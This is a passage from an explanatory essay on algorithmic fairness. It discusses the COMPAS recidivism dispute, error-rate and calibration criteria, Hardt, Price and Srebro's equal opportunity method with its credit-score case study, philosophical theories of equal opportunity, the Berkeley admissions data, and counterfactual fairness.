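| Detained, but would not have offended (false positives) | 24 | 8 |
| Released, and would have offended (false negatives) | 8 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 11% |

The court applies the same rule to every defendant and never overestimates anyone's risk, yet the false positive rate is four times as high in group X. A group's error rates depend on how many of its members are far above or below the cutoff, even though the fairness of the rule concerns how it treats people near the cutoff. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. To lower group X's false positive rate to 11%, the court would have to release about 44 people with a 60% risk. To raise group Y's rate to 43%, it would have to detain about 29 people with a 20% risk, which would help nobody in group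 X. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather have courts estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks similarly.

This example shows that a gap in error rates does not prove bias. The gap in Broward County may still have involved bias, because the court in the example knows everyone's true risk, while COMPAS only estimated it. In pairs of defendants where only one was arrested again, COMPAS gave that defendant the higher score about 64% to 71% of the time, depending on the analysis.

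One possible check is to compare defendants with similar records. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) discusses a criterion based on this idea, that Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions should be detained at equal rates. Chouldechova ran a related check on people who had no new arrest. Among them, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge. Those factors therefore explain some of the gap. The rest could come from other answers on the COMPAS questionnaire, whether or not those answers predict arrest.

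The philosopher Brian Hedden extended the argument in 2021 with an example that *People are not coins* (2022) recounts. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and flips it once. A predictor uses the label as that person's score. It's hard to see how any prediction could be fairer. The people are then divided between two rooms. In room A, 12 people have 75% coins and 8 have 12.5% coins. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. In the example, the predictor forecasts heads for every label above 50%, and each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as its label implies.

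| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value of "heads" | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, so the 2016 theorems do not explain these failures. The perfectly fair predictor violated 10 of the 11 criteria Hedden examined, all except calibration within groups. Hedden concluded that none of the 10 can be necessary for fairness. The 10 include predictive parity, so the argument also counts against Northpointe's main defense, though not against the calibration test that Flores and colleagues used.

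*People are not coins* replies that Hedden's coin example leaves out what people object to in tools like COMPAS. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's score comes from the records of other people who resemble the defendant in ways that someone chose to count. On this view, a criterion that is unnecessary when predicting from a person's own data may still be necessary when predicting from group data. The reply identifies what Hedden's argument needs, which is a correct individual probability to compare the score with, but it does not by itself establish that equal error rates are the right criterion for predictions from group data. Insurers had the same difficulty in deciding which death rate was a customer's "own".

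In a 2020 paper also called *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Robert Long directed the objection at equal false positive rates. Researchers who spoke of a "fairness tradeoff" between calibration and equal false positive rates had assumed that both measured something important. Long argued that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness at all. In the example of groups X and Y, a defendant with a 20% risk goes free in either group, and nobody is more likely to be detained because of their group.

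The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended a version of ProPublica's concern in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She distinguishes what a court should believe about a defendant from what it should do. Predictive parity bears on belief, but a court that acts on a prediction has to balance wrongly detaining people against wrongly releasing them, and the ratio of those two errors can indicate how it weighs them. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* lists the same measure among competing metrics as "equal cost ratios". In Broward County there were 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, or about three false positives for every two false negatives. Among white defendants there were 349 and 461, or about three for every four. Hellman takes a difference like this as a sign, though not proof, that the system gives less weight to one group's interests.

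The court in the earlier example has an error ratio of 3 in group X and 0.5 in group Y, even though it applies one cutoff to everyone and so makes the same trade-off in every case. This is a good objection to defining fairness by the ratio, but Hellman's weaker claim still holds. When most of the mistakes in one group are harsh and most of those in another are lenient, a court has a reason to ask whether it could predict better, or whether it should detain people on such uncertain forecasts at all. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist, told ProPublica that without equal error rates one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

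Calibration also has weaknesses as a defense of COMPAS, because very crude scores can satisfy it, as in the loan example. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining. If a bank scored applicants by neighborhood alone, its scores could be calibrated by race, but it could still refuse creditworthy people who live in neighborhoods with high default rates.

COMPAS was also much less consistent by sex than by race. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high risk. The tool was therefore unfair to women in Broward County by the standard Northpointe used to defend it. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite such cases to show that leaving out a protected attribute can harm the group the omission is meant to protect, and they note that Wisconsin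 uses separate tools for men and women.

### Arrest as a record of crime

Every figure in the dispute uses new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people counted as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught. The problem is worse when arrest rates differ between groups, and Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Black and white people who commit the same offense are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use.

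Suppose that 50 of 100 people in each of two groups will reoffend, and that police will arrest 40 of the 50 in the first group and 20 of the 50 in the second. A perfect tool would flag only the 50 people in each group who will reoffend. Measured against arrests, its predictive value would be 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, and its false positive rates would be 17% and 38%. It would fail both ProPublica's criterion and Northpointe's, and would look biased against the group that police arrest less. A tool that scored everyone in the first group 0.4 and everyone in the second 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated to the arrest records, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

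Laurel Eckhouse of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group objected in 2017 that the criminal justice system itself collects the data these tools rely on. Her editorial is quoted in Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool*. Flores and colleagues accepted that policing and prosecution might be biased, but thought that objective scores could still reduce the bias. Scores could do so if judges are more biased than arrest records, but a calibration test on arrests can't show that they do, because it assumes the arrest records are correct.

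A common remedy is to predict only violent crime, where researchers believe arrest records are more reliable. In Broward County this did not remove the gap between groups, since 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offense. The predictions were also much worse, and only 20% of the people COMPAS marked as higher risk for violence had such an arrest.

### Effects on research and later reassessments

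The dispute gave researchers both a problem and data to study it with. Jon Kleinberg told ProPublica that he and his colleagues had downloaded its files hoping to fix COMPAS, but found that the conflict could not be fixed. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) suggest in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* that the form of the data also influenced the field. ProPublica had the scores, each defendant's race and the later arrests, but not the formula or its exact inputs, so it could calculate only criteria that compare scores with outcomes across groups. Much early research on algorithmic fairness focused on such criteria, which computer scientists call "oblivious" because they ignore how a system reaches its predictions.

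Baer and colleagues think this was a mistake. Many ordinary complaints about unfairness concern the information a decision relies on, and two systems that rely on very different information can have the same error rates. They consider equalized odds misleading and want criteria that fit each case. They also credit the impossibility proofs with turning a statistical disagreement into a philosophical one. Some of the researchers who had proved the conflict had already called it "a subtle ethical question" in The Washington Post (2016).

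The dispute had less effect on courts. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica in December 2016 that they had changed nothing about how they used the scores. In July 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court mentioned the controversy in *State v. Loomis* but upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2017. COMPAS is still used as a teaching example. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the October 2026 notes for a University of Cambridge course, uses it as one of two cases of predictive algorithms, along with a program that directs police patrols.

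The data that everyone used contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of records if they had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. This inflated the two-year rate of new arrests to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% after correction. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, because each covers only people with the same outcome, and including too many people with arrests does not affect the share of them whom COMPAS had flagged.

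The predictive value of a higher-risk rating, meaning the share of defendants given that rating who are arrested again, depends on how common new arrests are in each group. If the odds of a new arrest fall by the same proportion in both groups, Chouldechova's formula implies that this value drops from 63% to about 54% for Black defendants and from 59% to about 50% for white defendants. ProPublica's comparison of error rates therefore still holds after the correction, and so does Northpointe's claim that the rating meant much the same for both groups.

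## Equality of opportunity as a formula, 2016

Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that one group bears the burden of a tool's uncertainty unless error rates are equal. He had just co-written a method for equalizing them. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave machine learning the terms "equalized odds" and "equal opportunity" and showed how to adjust an existing score to satisfy either one. In 1973, Cole had proposed a rule identical to equal opportunity, but the paper does not cite her.

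### The White House reports and the case for a new criterion

The paper opens with two White House reports. The first came from a 90-day review that President Obama ordered in a January 2014 speech about intelligence gathering. The review was meant to be about privacy, but PBS reported that discrimination emerged as an unexpected concern. For example, civil rights leaders told officials about employers who rated job applicants by mapping where they lived. The report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), warned of "the potential of encoding discrimination in automated decisions", a phrase that Hardt and his coauthors quote. In the report, the passage leads into a discussion of new consumer scores that are not covered by the laws on credit scoring, whereas the case study in Hardt's paper uses ordinary credit scores.

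The second report, from May 2016, called for "equal opportunity by design", a slogan that does not specify what has to be equal. The Center for Data Innovation's *The White House Is Starting to Get It Right on Big Data* (2016) welcomed the report for treating data as part of the solution to discrimination.

Hardt and colleagues reject two other approaches, ignoring race and demographic parity, before proposing their own. They argue that ignoring race does not work because other data reveal it. They repeat Dwork and colleagues' objection that a bank could satisfy demographic parity while choosing well in one group and badly in the other, and add that this can happen without malice if the bank has little data on the second group. Demographic parity can also forbid perfect prediction. If 60% of one group and 30% of another will repay, a lender that lent to exactly those people would violate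 demographic parity. In their view such a lender "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because its decisions match what happens.

Much of the paper depends on treating the recorded outcome as the standard for a fair decision. Equalized odds follows fairly directly from this. It allows decisions to differ between groups only as far as outcomes do, so a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Equal opportunity applies this requirement only to people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as those who repay their loans.

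### Separate thresholds and a lottery

The method leaves the original model alone and adjusts how the lender uses its scores. For equal opportunity, the lender sets a separate threshold for each group so that the same share of repayers clears it. Many sets of thresholds do this, and the lender picks the most profitable. (In American hiring, the 1991 ban on different cutoff scores would stand in the way.)

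Equalized odds is harder because both the true and false positive rates have to match across groups. Each threshold gives a group one pair of these rates, and there may be no useful pair that both groups can reach. Hardt and colleagues solve this by giving each group two thresholds. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between.

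The loan example from the start shows what equalized odds can involve. The lender approves 80% of repayers in both groups, but it also approves 30% of non-repayers in group A and only 8.6% in group B. If it has only its original decisions to work with, it can equalize the approval rates for non-repayers by keeping its decisions for group A and making those for group B less accurate. In group B, it would approve each of the 30 people it had accepted with a probability of 94% and each of the 70 it had refused with a probability of 24%. On average, 24 repayers in group B would still get loans, but so would 21 non-repayers instead of 6. As Hardt and colleagues put it, equalized odds means the lender must "classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

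### The credit score case study

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tests its criteria on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, which corresponded to a default rate of 18%. The paper's hypothetical lender breaks even at that rate, so lending to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing a non-defaulter.

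| Rule | How the lender sets its thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, at the score where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | So that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | So that the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
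| Demographic parity | So that the same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Under the race-blind rule, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. Equalized odds cost over twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default most accurately for white people, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy.

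Equal opportunity can never cost more than equalized odds, because any rule that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity. Demographic parity's last place in the ranking, however, depends on these data. The percentages don't estimate what a real bank would lose. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account because it is common enough to show the differences clearly. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%.

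"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" argues for equal opportunity mainly on the basis of incentives. Under a race-blind rule, a lender loses little by predicting badly for a small group, and creditworthy members of that group are refused loans as a result. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to lower the group's threshold until enough of those who would repay are approved, and it bears the losses on the others it approves. It can reduce those losses by collecting better data, which the applicants can't do for it. Cole had made much the same argument about colleges with poor tests. The argument leaves out the harm that loans may do to the extra borrowers who default.

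### Two causal stories with identical numbers

Hardt and colleagues made equalized odds an "oblivious" criterion, one that ignores how a system reaches its predictions, because looking at individual features would require subjective interpretation or assumptions about causes. They then used an invented example to prove how much such a criterion misses.

Two groups of equal size are coded +1 and −1, and 88% of the first and 12% of the second repay their loans. In the first story, the lender knows each applicant's financial record, which is related to group only through repayment, and a trait such as the language spoken at home, which reveals the applicant's group but nothing more about repayment. The best prediction adds the group code to the record. Two applicants from different groups with the same record of 0 therefore score 1 and −1, which correspond to an 88% and a 12% chance of repaying.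 This looks like racial profiling. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to use the record alone.

In the second story, the lender knows only each applicant's wealth, which directly affects repayment and is higher on average in the first group. The best score is wealth itself, so equally wealthy people get equal scores. Yet this score also violates equalized odds. To satisfy it, the lender must subtract 1 from the first group's scores and add 1 to the second group's. A person in the first group with wealth of 1 and a person in the second with wealth of −1 then get the same score, although their chances of repaying are 88% and 12%.

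| | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Best-predicting score | Adjusts for group | Ignores group |
| Score that satisfies equalized odds | Ignores group | Adjusts for group |

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that groups, outcomes and both scores have the same joint distribution in the two stories, which means no oblivious test can tell the stories apart. In both, the best-predicting score fails equalized odds but passes a check that each score means the same in both groups. ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's predictive values have the same limitation. Even someone who saw the record, the language and the wealth figures together could not tell which story was true without an assumption about what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore say that neither meeting nor violating their criterion proves whether a system is fair. They recommend using it to find cases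 that need a closer look.

### Three theories of equal opportunity

Philosophers had debated equality of opportunity for decades and meant several things by it. The oldest idea, formal equality of opportunity or "careers open to talents", requires that positions be open to everyone and that selectors consider only relevant qualifications. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, point out that an employer can meet this standard by ignoring sex, even if prejudice kept women from getting the required degrees. In machine learning, they equate formal equality of opportunity with deleting the protected attribute, which Hardt and colleagues had dismissed as ineffective.

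John Rawls argued for a more demanding standard, fair equality of opportunity, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under this standard, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues observe in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) that this would require massive redistribution, because families give children such unequal starts.

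The economist John Roemer divides the causes of a person's success into circumstances, for which we should not hold people responsible, and effort, which covers everything else, including things nobody would normally call effort. He proposes that each society decide democratically where to draw the line. Opportunity is equal when results depend only on effort. Because circumstances also influence how much effort people make, Roemer measures effort by a person's rank among others in the same circumstances.

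Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and sex as circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On their reading of Rawls, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. On Roemer's theory, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first among applicants of their own sex. Bob ranks second among the men, so he may get a worse job than Alice. The US Employment Service compared people in the same way when it used race-normed percentiles.

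### Metrics as claims about responsibility

Heidari and colleagues use these theories to derive fairness metrics. They compare the benefit R that a person receives from a model with the benefit M that the person merits, counting only what they are responsible for. The difference, U = R − M, is the person's advantage. In the Rawlsian version, equally deserving people must have the same prospect of an advantage in every group:

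P(U = u | M = m, G = A) = P(U = u | M = m, G = B), for every u and m

Now let the benefit be the decision itself, so R = D. If people merit whatever their recorded outcome indicates, then M = Y, and the condition becomes equalized odds, meaning that people with the same outcome have the same chance of approval in each group. If everyone has the same merit, M is constant and drops out, which leaves demographic parity.

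| Metric | What a person merits | What a person receives | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The decision | Rawls |
| Equalized odds | The recorded outcome | The decision | Rawls |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | An error or a correct prediction | Rawls |
| Equal predictive values | The predicted outcome | The recorded outcome | Roemer |

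Equal accuracy fares badly because it doesn't distinguish errors that help people from errors that hurt them. Equal predictive values (predictive parity plus a matching condition for refused applicants) rests on the odd idea that people deserve whatever the model predicts for them. Heidari and colleagues defend this idea with the example of drunk driving. The law punishes drunk drivers equally for taking the same risk, although only some of them crash. This argument works when people choose the risk, but it is much less convincing for COMPAS, which, as Binns notes in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, used information about defendants' families, social circles and neighborhoods.

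The last row also drops the distinctive part of Roemer's theory, which is that people are ranked within their own group. The derivation gives everyone with a favorable prediction the same rank, but in the loan example the approved applicants are the top 60% of group A and the top 30% of group B, so their ranks differ under Roemer's method.

A small change to the loan example shows how a view about responsibility can determine which metric to use. Suppose that 60 people in group A and 30 in group B have savings, and that only they will repay. If the savings come from thrift, they count as effort, so savers merit loans and should have the same chance of getting one in either group. The lender approves 80% of savers in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity, but not equalized odds, because it treats non-savers in the two groups differently.

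If the savings are inherited instead, they become a circumstance, and nobody in the example merits a loan more than anyone else. The theory then requires demographic parity between the groups. The lender fails it, approving 60% of one group and 30% of the other, although no loan, score or repayment has changed. Taken strictly, the theory would also bar the lender from preferring savers within each group, since differences in savings there are a circumstance too.

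If people's savings depend on both their thrift and their families' wealth, the lender could follow Roemer and rank applicants by savings within their own group. Approval would then depend only on rank, so approval rates would be equal across groups, but the lender could still favor the bigger savers in each.

Heidari and colleagues use the mapping to reinterpret the theorems that followed the COMPAS dispute, arguing that equalized odds and equal predictive values conflict because they assume different things about responsibility. They see little reason to want both metrics, because usually at most one of those assumptions is acceptable. But people can want a metric for reasons unrelated to merit. A judge, for example, may need a score to mean the same thing for every defendant in order to read it correctly.

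The researchers also tested what happens when a metric's assumptions do not hold, using crime data from 1,994 American communities. An existing method soon closed the gaps in prediction errors between mostly white and mostly minority communities, but it left the worse-off group with very low average welfare. A method that maximized that group's welfare gave it a much higher average but left larger error gaps. Because the researchers made up the welfare formulas for the test, the result shows that closing error gaps can leave the worse-off group with low welfare, but not how often this happens.

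### Whether the theory or the formula came first

The evidence suggests that the equal opportunity metric was linked to philosophical theory only after it was defined. Hardt and colleagues cite 15 works on computer science, statistics, law and government policy, none of them by a political philosopher. Heidari and colleagues published their mapping two years later and present it as a way of understanding existing metrics. The name can also be explained without philosophy, since the White House had just used the phrase and the federal agency that enforces Title VII is called the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

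Binns describes the field's early appeals to political philosophy as "limited and somewhat ad-hoc". His examples are "Fairness Through Awareness" and the 2016 paper "Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning"; they do not include the work of Hardt, Price and Srebro.

Other papers see a deeper influence from philosophy. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) places much of the field in the "long shadow" of Rawls and similar philosophers, and its leading example is again "Fairness Through Awareness". *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) argues that most proposals draw on moral and political philosophy, which researchers often understand naively. Rawls may well have influenced people who never cite him, by making fairness so central to political thought. Such influence is hard to test, and it would not explain why the formula compares true positive rates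 in particular.

Kuppler and colleagues compared the standard metrics with the main theories of distributive justice, the branch of philosophy about who should get what, and called the connection "weak". They found only two links. Metrics based on errors apply equality of opportunity to the distribution of mistakes, and demographic parity reflects luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off because of bad luck they did not choose. None of the standard metrics reflected the view that everyone should have enough, or the view that the worst off should come first.

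They think even the first link is mistaken. Equalized odds allows a higher error rate among people who will repay than among people who won't, as long as each rate is the same across groups. They argue that repaying may entitle someone to a loan but not to a more accurate prediction. This is a fair criticism of equalized odds as a rule for distributing errors. It is a weaker objection to equal opportunity in lending, where the error is refusing a loan to someone with a claim to it.

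Equality of opportunity is also the wrong ideal for some decisions. Binns gives the example of a test for voters. Everyone might have the same opportunity to take it, but the right to vote should not depend on talent or effort. For airport security checks, Binns suggests that equal rates may matter more than accuracy, to avoid singling out any group.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) identifies problems in earlier attempts to connect the metrics with the theories and proposes a new mapping that accounts for structural injustice. Practitioners have largely used neither the earlier mappings nor the new one. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, audits usually compute a metric such as equal opportunity as a single number and compare it with a fixed threshold, such as four-fifths. The thesis argues that these numbers are unreliable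 for small groups. Equal opportunity is especially prone to this problem because it counts only people with the favorable outcome. In a group with ten people who would repay a loan, refusing one more of them lowers the true positive rate by ten percentage points.

### Past injustice in the recorded outcome

The most serious objection to equal opportunity is that it takes recorded outcomes as given. A lender that gives repayers in both groups the same chance of a loan has accepted that 60% of one group and 30% of the other are repayers. Heidari and colleagues warn that such records at best describe the present, which past injustice may have shaped. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity would require that people had a fair chance to become creditworthy. The formula applies only after that point, so it is closer to formal equality of opportunity than its place in the Rawlsian mapping suggests.

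Binns makes a related point by quoting the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who wrote that statistical facts "are often facts about how we choose to act". If a society's choices keep one group poor, its lenders cannot treat that group's repayment rate as a plain fact that justifies refusing its members loans.

Hardt and colleagues advise users to choose reliable target variables, because the measurement of an outcome may be biased. This helps when records are inaccurate, but not when they accurately describe something unjust.

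Kuppler and colleagues offer a reply for that case, although they are defending accurate prediction in general, not equal opportunity. They separate predicting from deciding, and argue that a model should describe the world as it is, including the effects of injustice, while the rule for allocating benefits should correct those effects. Their example is an agency that offers training to people likely to stay unemployed. Suppose that, because of discrimination, 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men will still be out of work in six months. An accurate model would flag those 60 women and 40 men, so the agency would offer training to more women than men. A model adjusted for demographic parity might flag 50 of each, in which case at least 10 women who need training would miss out and at least 10 men who don't need it would be offered a place.

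The reply works because the agency gives more to people with worse prospects. A lender does the opposite, so an accurate prediction passes the injustice on to the applicant. Kuppler and colleagues assume a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker" who will choose a rule that corrects the injustice, but a company that lends for profit has little reason to choose one. A public lender might approve people in group B at a lower predicted chance of repayment and cover the losses. It would then be using separate thresholds again and would have to decide how much it was willing to lose.

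## Counterfactual fairness and the legal idea of but-for cause, 2017

Hardt and colleagues used two causal stories to show that decisions made for different reasons can produce identical statistics. Discrimination lawyers examine the reasons directly by asking whether the employer would have made the same decision if the person had been of another race or sex. If not, race or sex was a "but-for" cause of the decision. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court called this question central to any employment discrimination case and specified that the comparison assumes "everything else had been the same". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex is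 a but-for cause of his firing.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) applies a test similar to but-for cause to predictive systems. By its definition, a system treats someone fairly if its prediction about them would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. But race and sex also influence people's schooling, income and choices, so anyone applying the definition has to decide which of these would have been different too.

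### The Berkeley admissions data

In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study. Departments made the decisions, so Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked at each one separately in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), and the gap disappeared. Freedman, Pisani and Purves give the figures for the six largest departments in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (1998).

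| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues recalculated the overall admission rates as if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, and got 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Bickel and his coauthors cleared the admissions committees and attributed women's choice of departments to wider social pressures.

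That conclusion depends on treating the choice of department as a legitimate reason for the gap. Kusner and colleagues do so on the grounds that applicants choose freely whatever their cultural background. But if departments A and B had a reputation for treating women badly, women's choices would themselves result from discrimination. The Berkeley figures don't show why so few women applied to A and B. In *Griggs*, Duke Power could also point to an intermediate step, whether applicants had finished high school, and the Supreme Court held that this requirement was itself unlawful.

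Comparing men and women within a department can also mislead if something unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose a department gets 100 male applicants, half of them strong, and 20 female applicants, all strong because weaker women were afraid to apply. It admits 80% of the strong men and 40% of the weak men, or 60% of the men overall. If it also admits 60% of the women, the overall rates match even though strong women are admitted less often than strong men.

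The statistician William Kruskal made this kind of objection to Bickel. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) know of no earlier work that settles the Berkeley case while allowing for such hidden causes. Their paper, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, proposes a test that does, using an inequality from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If sex has no direct effect on admission, a department that would admit someone as a man would also admit them as a woman. The share of all men who apply there and get in, plus the share of all women who apply there and get rejected, then cannot exceed 100%. This is because, regardless of sex, the department would admit the kind of people in the first share and reject the kind in the second. The same limit applies with the sexes swapped.

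For the six departments in the table, the highest such sum is about 26%, so these data are consistent with no direct discrimination. But it would be only 37% even if all six departments had rejected every woman. When applicants are spread over many departments, this inequality is almost impossible to violate, so satisfying it is very weak evidence of fairness.

### From a causal diagram to a prediction

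A causal diagram shows assumptions about what affects what. An arrow from sex to department, for example, means that changing a person's sex could change which department they apply to. The usual Berkeley diagram also has an arrow from department to admission. A direct arrow from sex to admission would mean that committees treat men and women who apply to the same department differently.

To calculate what would have happened to a particular person, Kusner and colleagues need more than arrows. They need an equation for each variable, and background factors that nothing else in the diagram causes. With G for a person's actual group, X for their other recorded features and D for the prediction, counterfactual fairness requires

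P(D[G ← A] = d | X = x, G = A) = P(D[G ← B] = d | X = x, G = A), for every d and x

Here D[G ← B] is the prediction a person would get if we set their group to B and changed everything their group affects. Both sides describe the same person, who actually belongs to group A. The condition must also hold for people who actually belong to group B.

Take Ana from the college example, who scored 1300. Suppose the college's model says that an applicant's score equals their underlying ability, minus 100 points if they belong to Ana's group. The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from a 2016 textbook by Pearl and two coauthors:

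1. Use what is known about Ana to infer the background factors. Her ability must be 1400.
2. Change her group to Ben's and leave her ability alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group. Her score becomes 1400.

A college that predicts success from raw scores fails counterfactual fairness, because it would have made a different prediction for Ana if she had been in the other group. It would pass if it predicted from ability instead.

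A court that kept everything else the same would compare Ana with Carl, who also scored 1300 but isn't disadvantaged. The college treats them alike, so race is not a but-for cause of its decision. Counterfactual fairness instead compares Ana with the person she would have been if her race were different, so it takes into account disadvantages from long before she applied. In this respect it is closer to disparate impact law, but unlike that law, it gives the college no chance to justify using the test.

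The simplest way to satisfy the formula is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect, but there may be very little of it. Removing the attribute itself can make predictions less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose aggressive customers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. If the insurer ignores race and charges more for red cars, it overcharges that group. If it uses race as well, it can work out how much of a driver's taste for red reflects aggression and charge only for that.

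### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and scores on the law school entrance exam, the LSAT. They believed that race and sex affected all three, so they had no unaffected information to use.

"Counterfactual Fairness" describes two fair models. One assumes that an unobserved factor, "knowledge", influences exam scores and both earlier and later grades, and it predicts from an estimate of that factor. The other takes each student's earlier grades and exam score, subtracts the amount predicted from race and sex, and uses the remainder. This compares students with the average for their own group, much as race-norming does.

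| Model | Information used to predict | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam score, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Exam score, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair, with subtraction | Parts of exam score and grades that race and sex don't predict | 0.918 |
| Fair, with knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models predicted students' law-school grades with errors 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. The researchers consider those grades biased, so part of the lost accuracy comes from not predicting the effects of bias.

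They then used the knowledge model to simulate what each student's record would have been with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference because the link between sex and students' scores and grades was weak in the model. They assumed the knowledge model was true, so the experiment could not have revealed a mistake in it. Kusner and colleagues reply that machine-learning researchers normally test causal methods this way.

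Unlike Hardt and colleagues, Kusner and colleagues do not judge a decision's fairness against the recorded outcome. If prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work, and more of that group default on loans as a result, a lender that predicted every default correctly would still violate counterfactual fairness.

### Choosing the arrows and the unfair paths

The knowledge model has no arrow from race to knowledge, which implies that knowledge has the same distribution in every racial group, whatever schools people went to. This is hard to believe of knowledge in the ordinary sense, since worse schools presumably teach people less, but easier to believe of something like potential. A law school that cares about what students already know would add the arrow, and then it couldn't use knowledge either.

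In a second example, about police stops in New York, Kusner and colleagues call the unobserved factor "criminality" and again assume it is independent of race. They say they do not claim a solid theoretical basis for that model. More generally, they warn that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments, and that the untestable parts of a model are "conjectures".

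Even people who agree on the diagram can disagree about which of its paths are unfair. An appendix to the 2017 paper therefore gives a version of the criterion that lets the modeler list the unfair paths and leave the effects of the others in place. Bhadane and colleagues work out what each version implies for Berkeley, assuming no hidden causes. The original version implies demographic parity, so the university fails, because it admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. If department choice counts as a fair path, the criterion requires men and women to have equal chances of admission within each department, and the university passes.

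Bothmann and colleagues describe the moral choice as one about responsibility. Ethnicity may affect where people live and how much education they get, and a society may decide not to hold those effects against anyone. But education has other causes too, so people still have to negotiate how much of a difference in education to disregard. Bothmann and colleagues call the resulting standard a "fictitious, normatively desired" world. Choosing which attributes to protect is also a moral decision. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024), Ricardo Silva, one of the criterion's inventors, calls it a value judgment that no automated procedure should make.

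### The dispute over demographic parity

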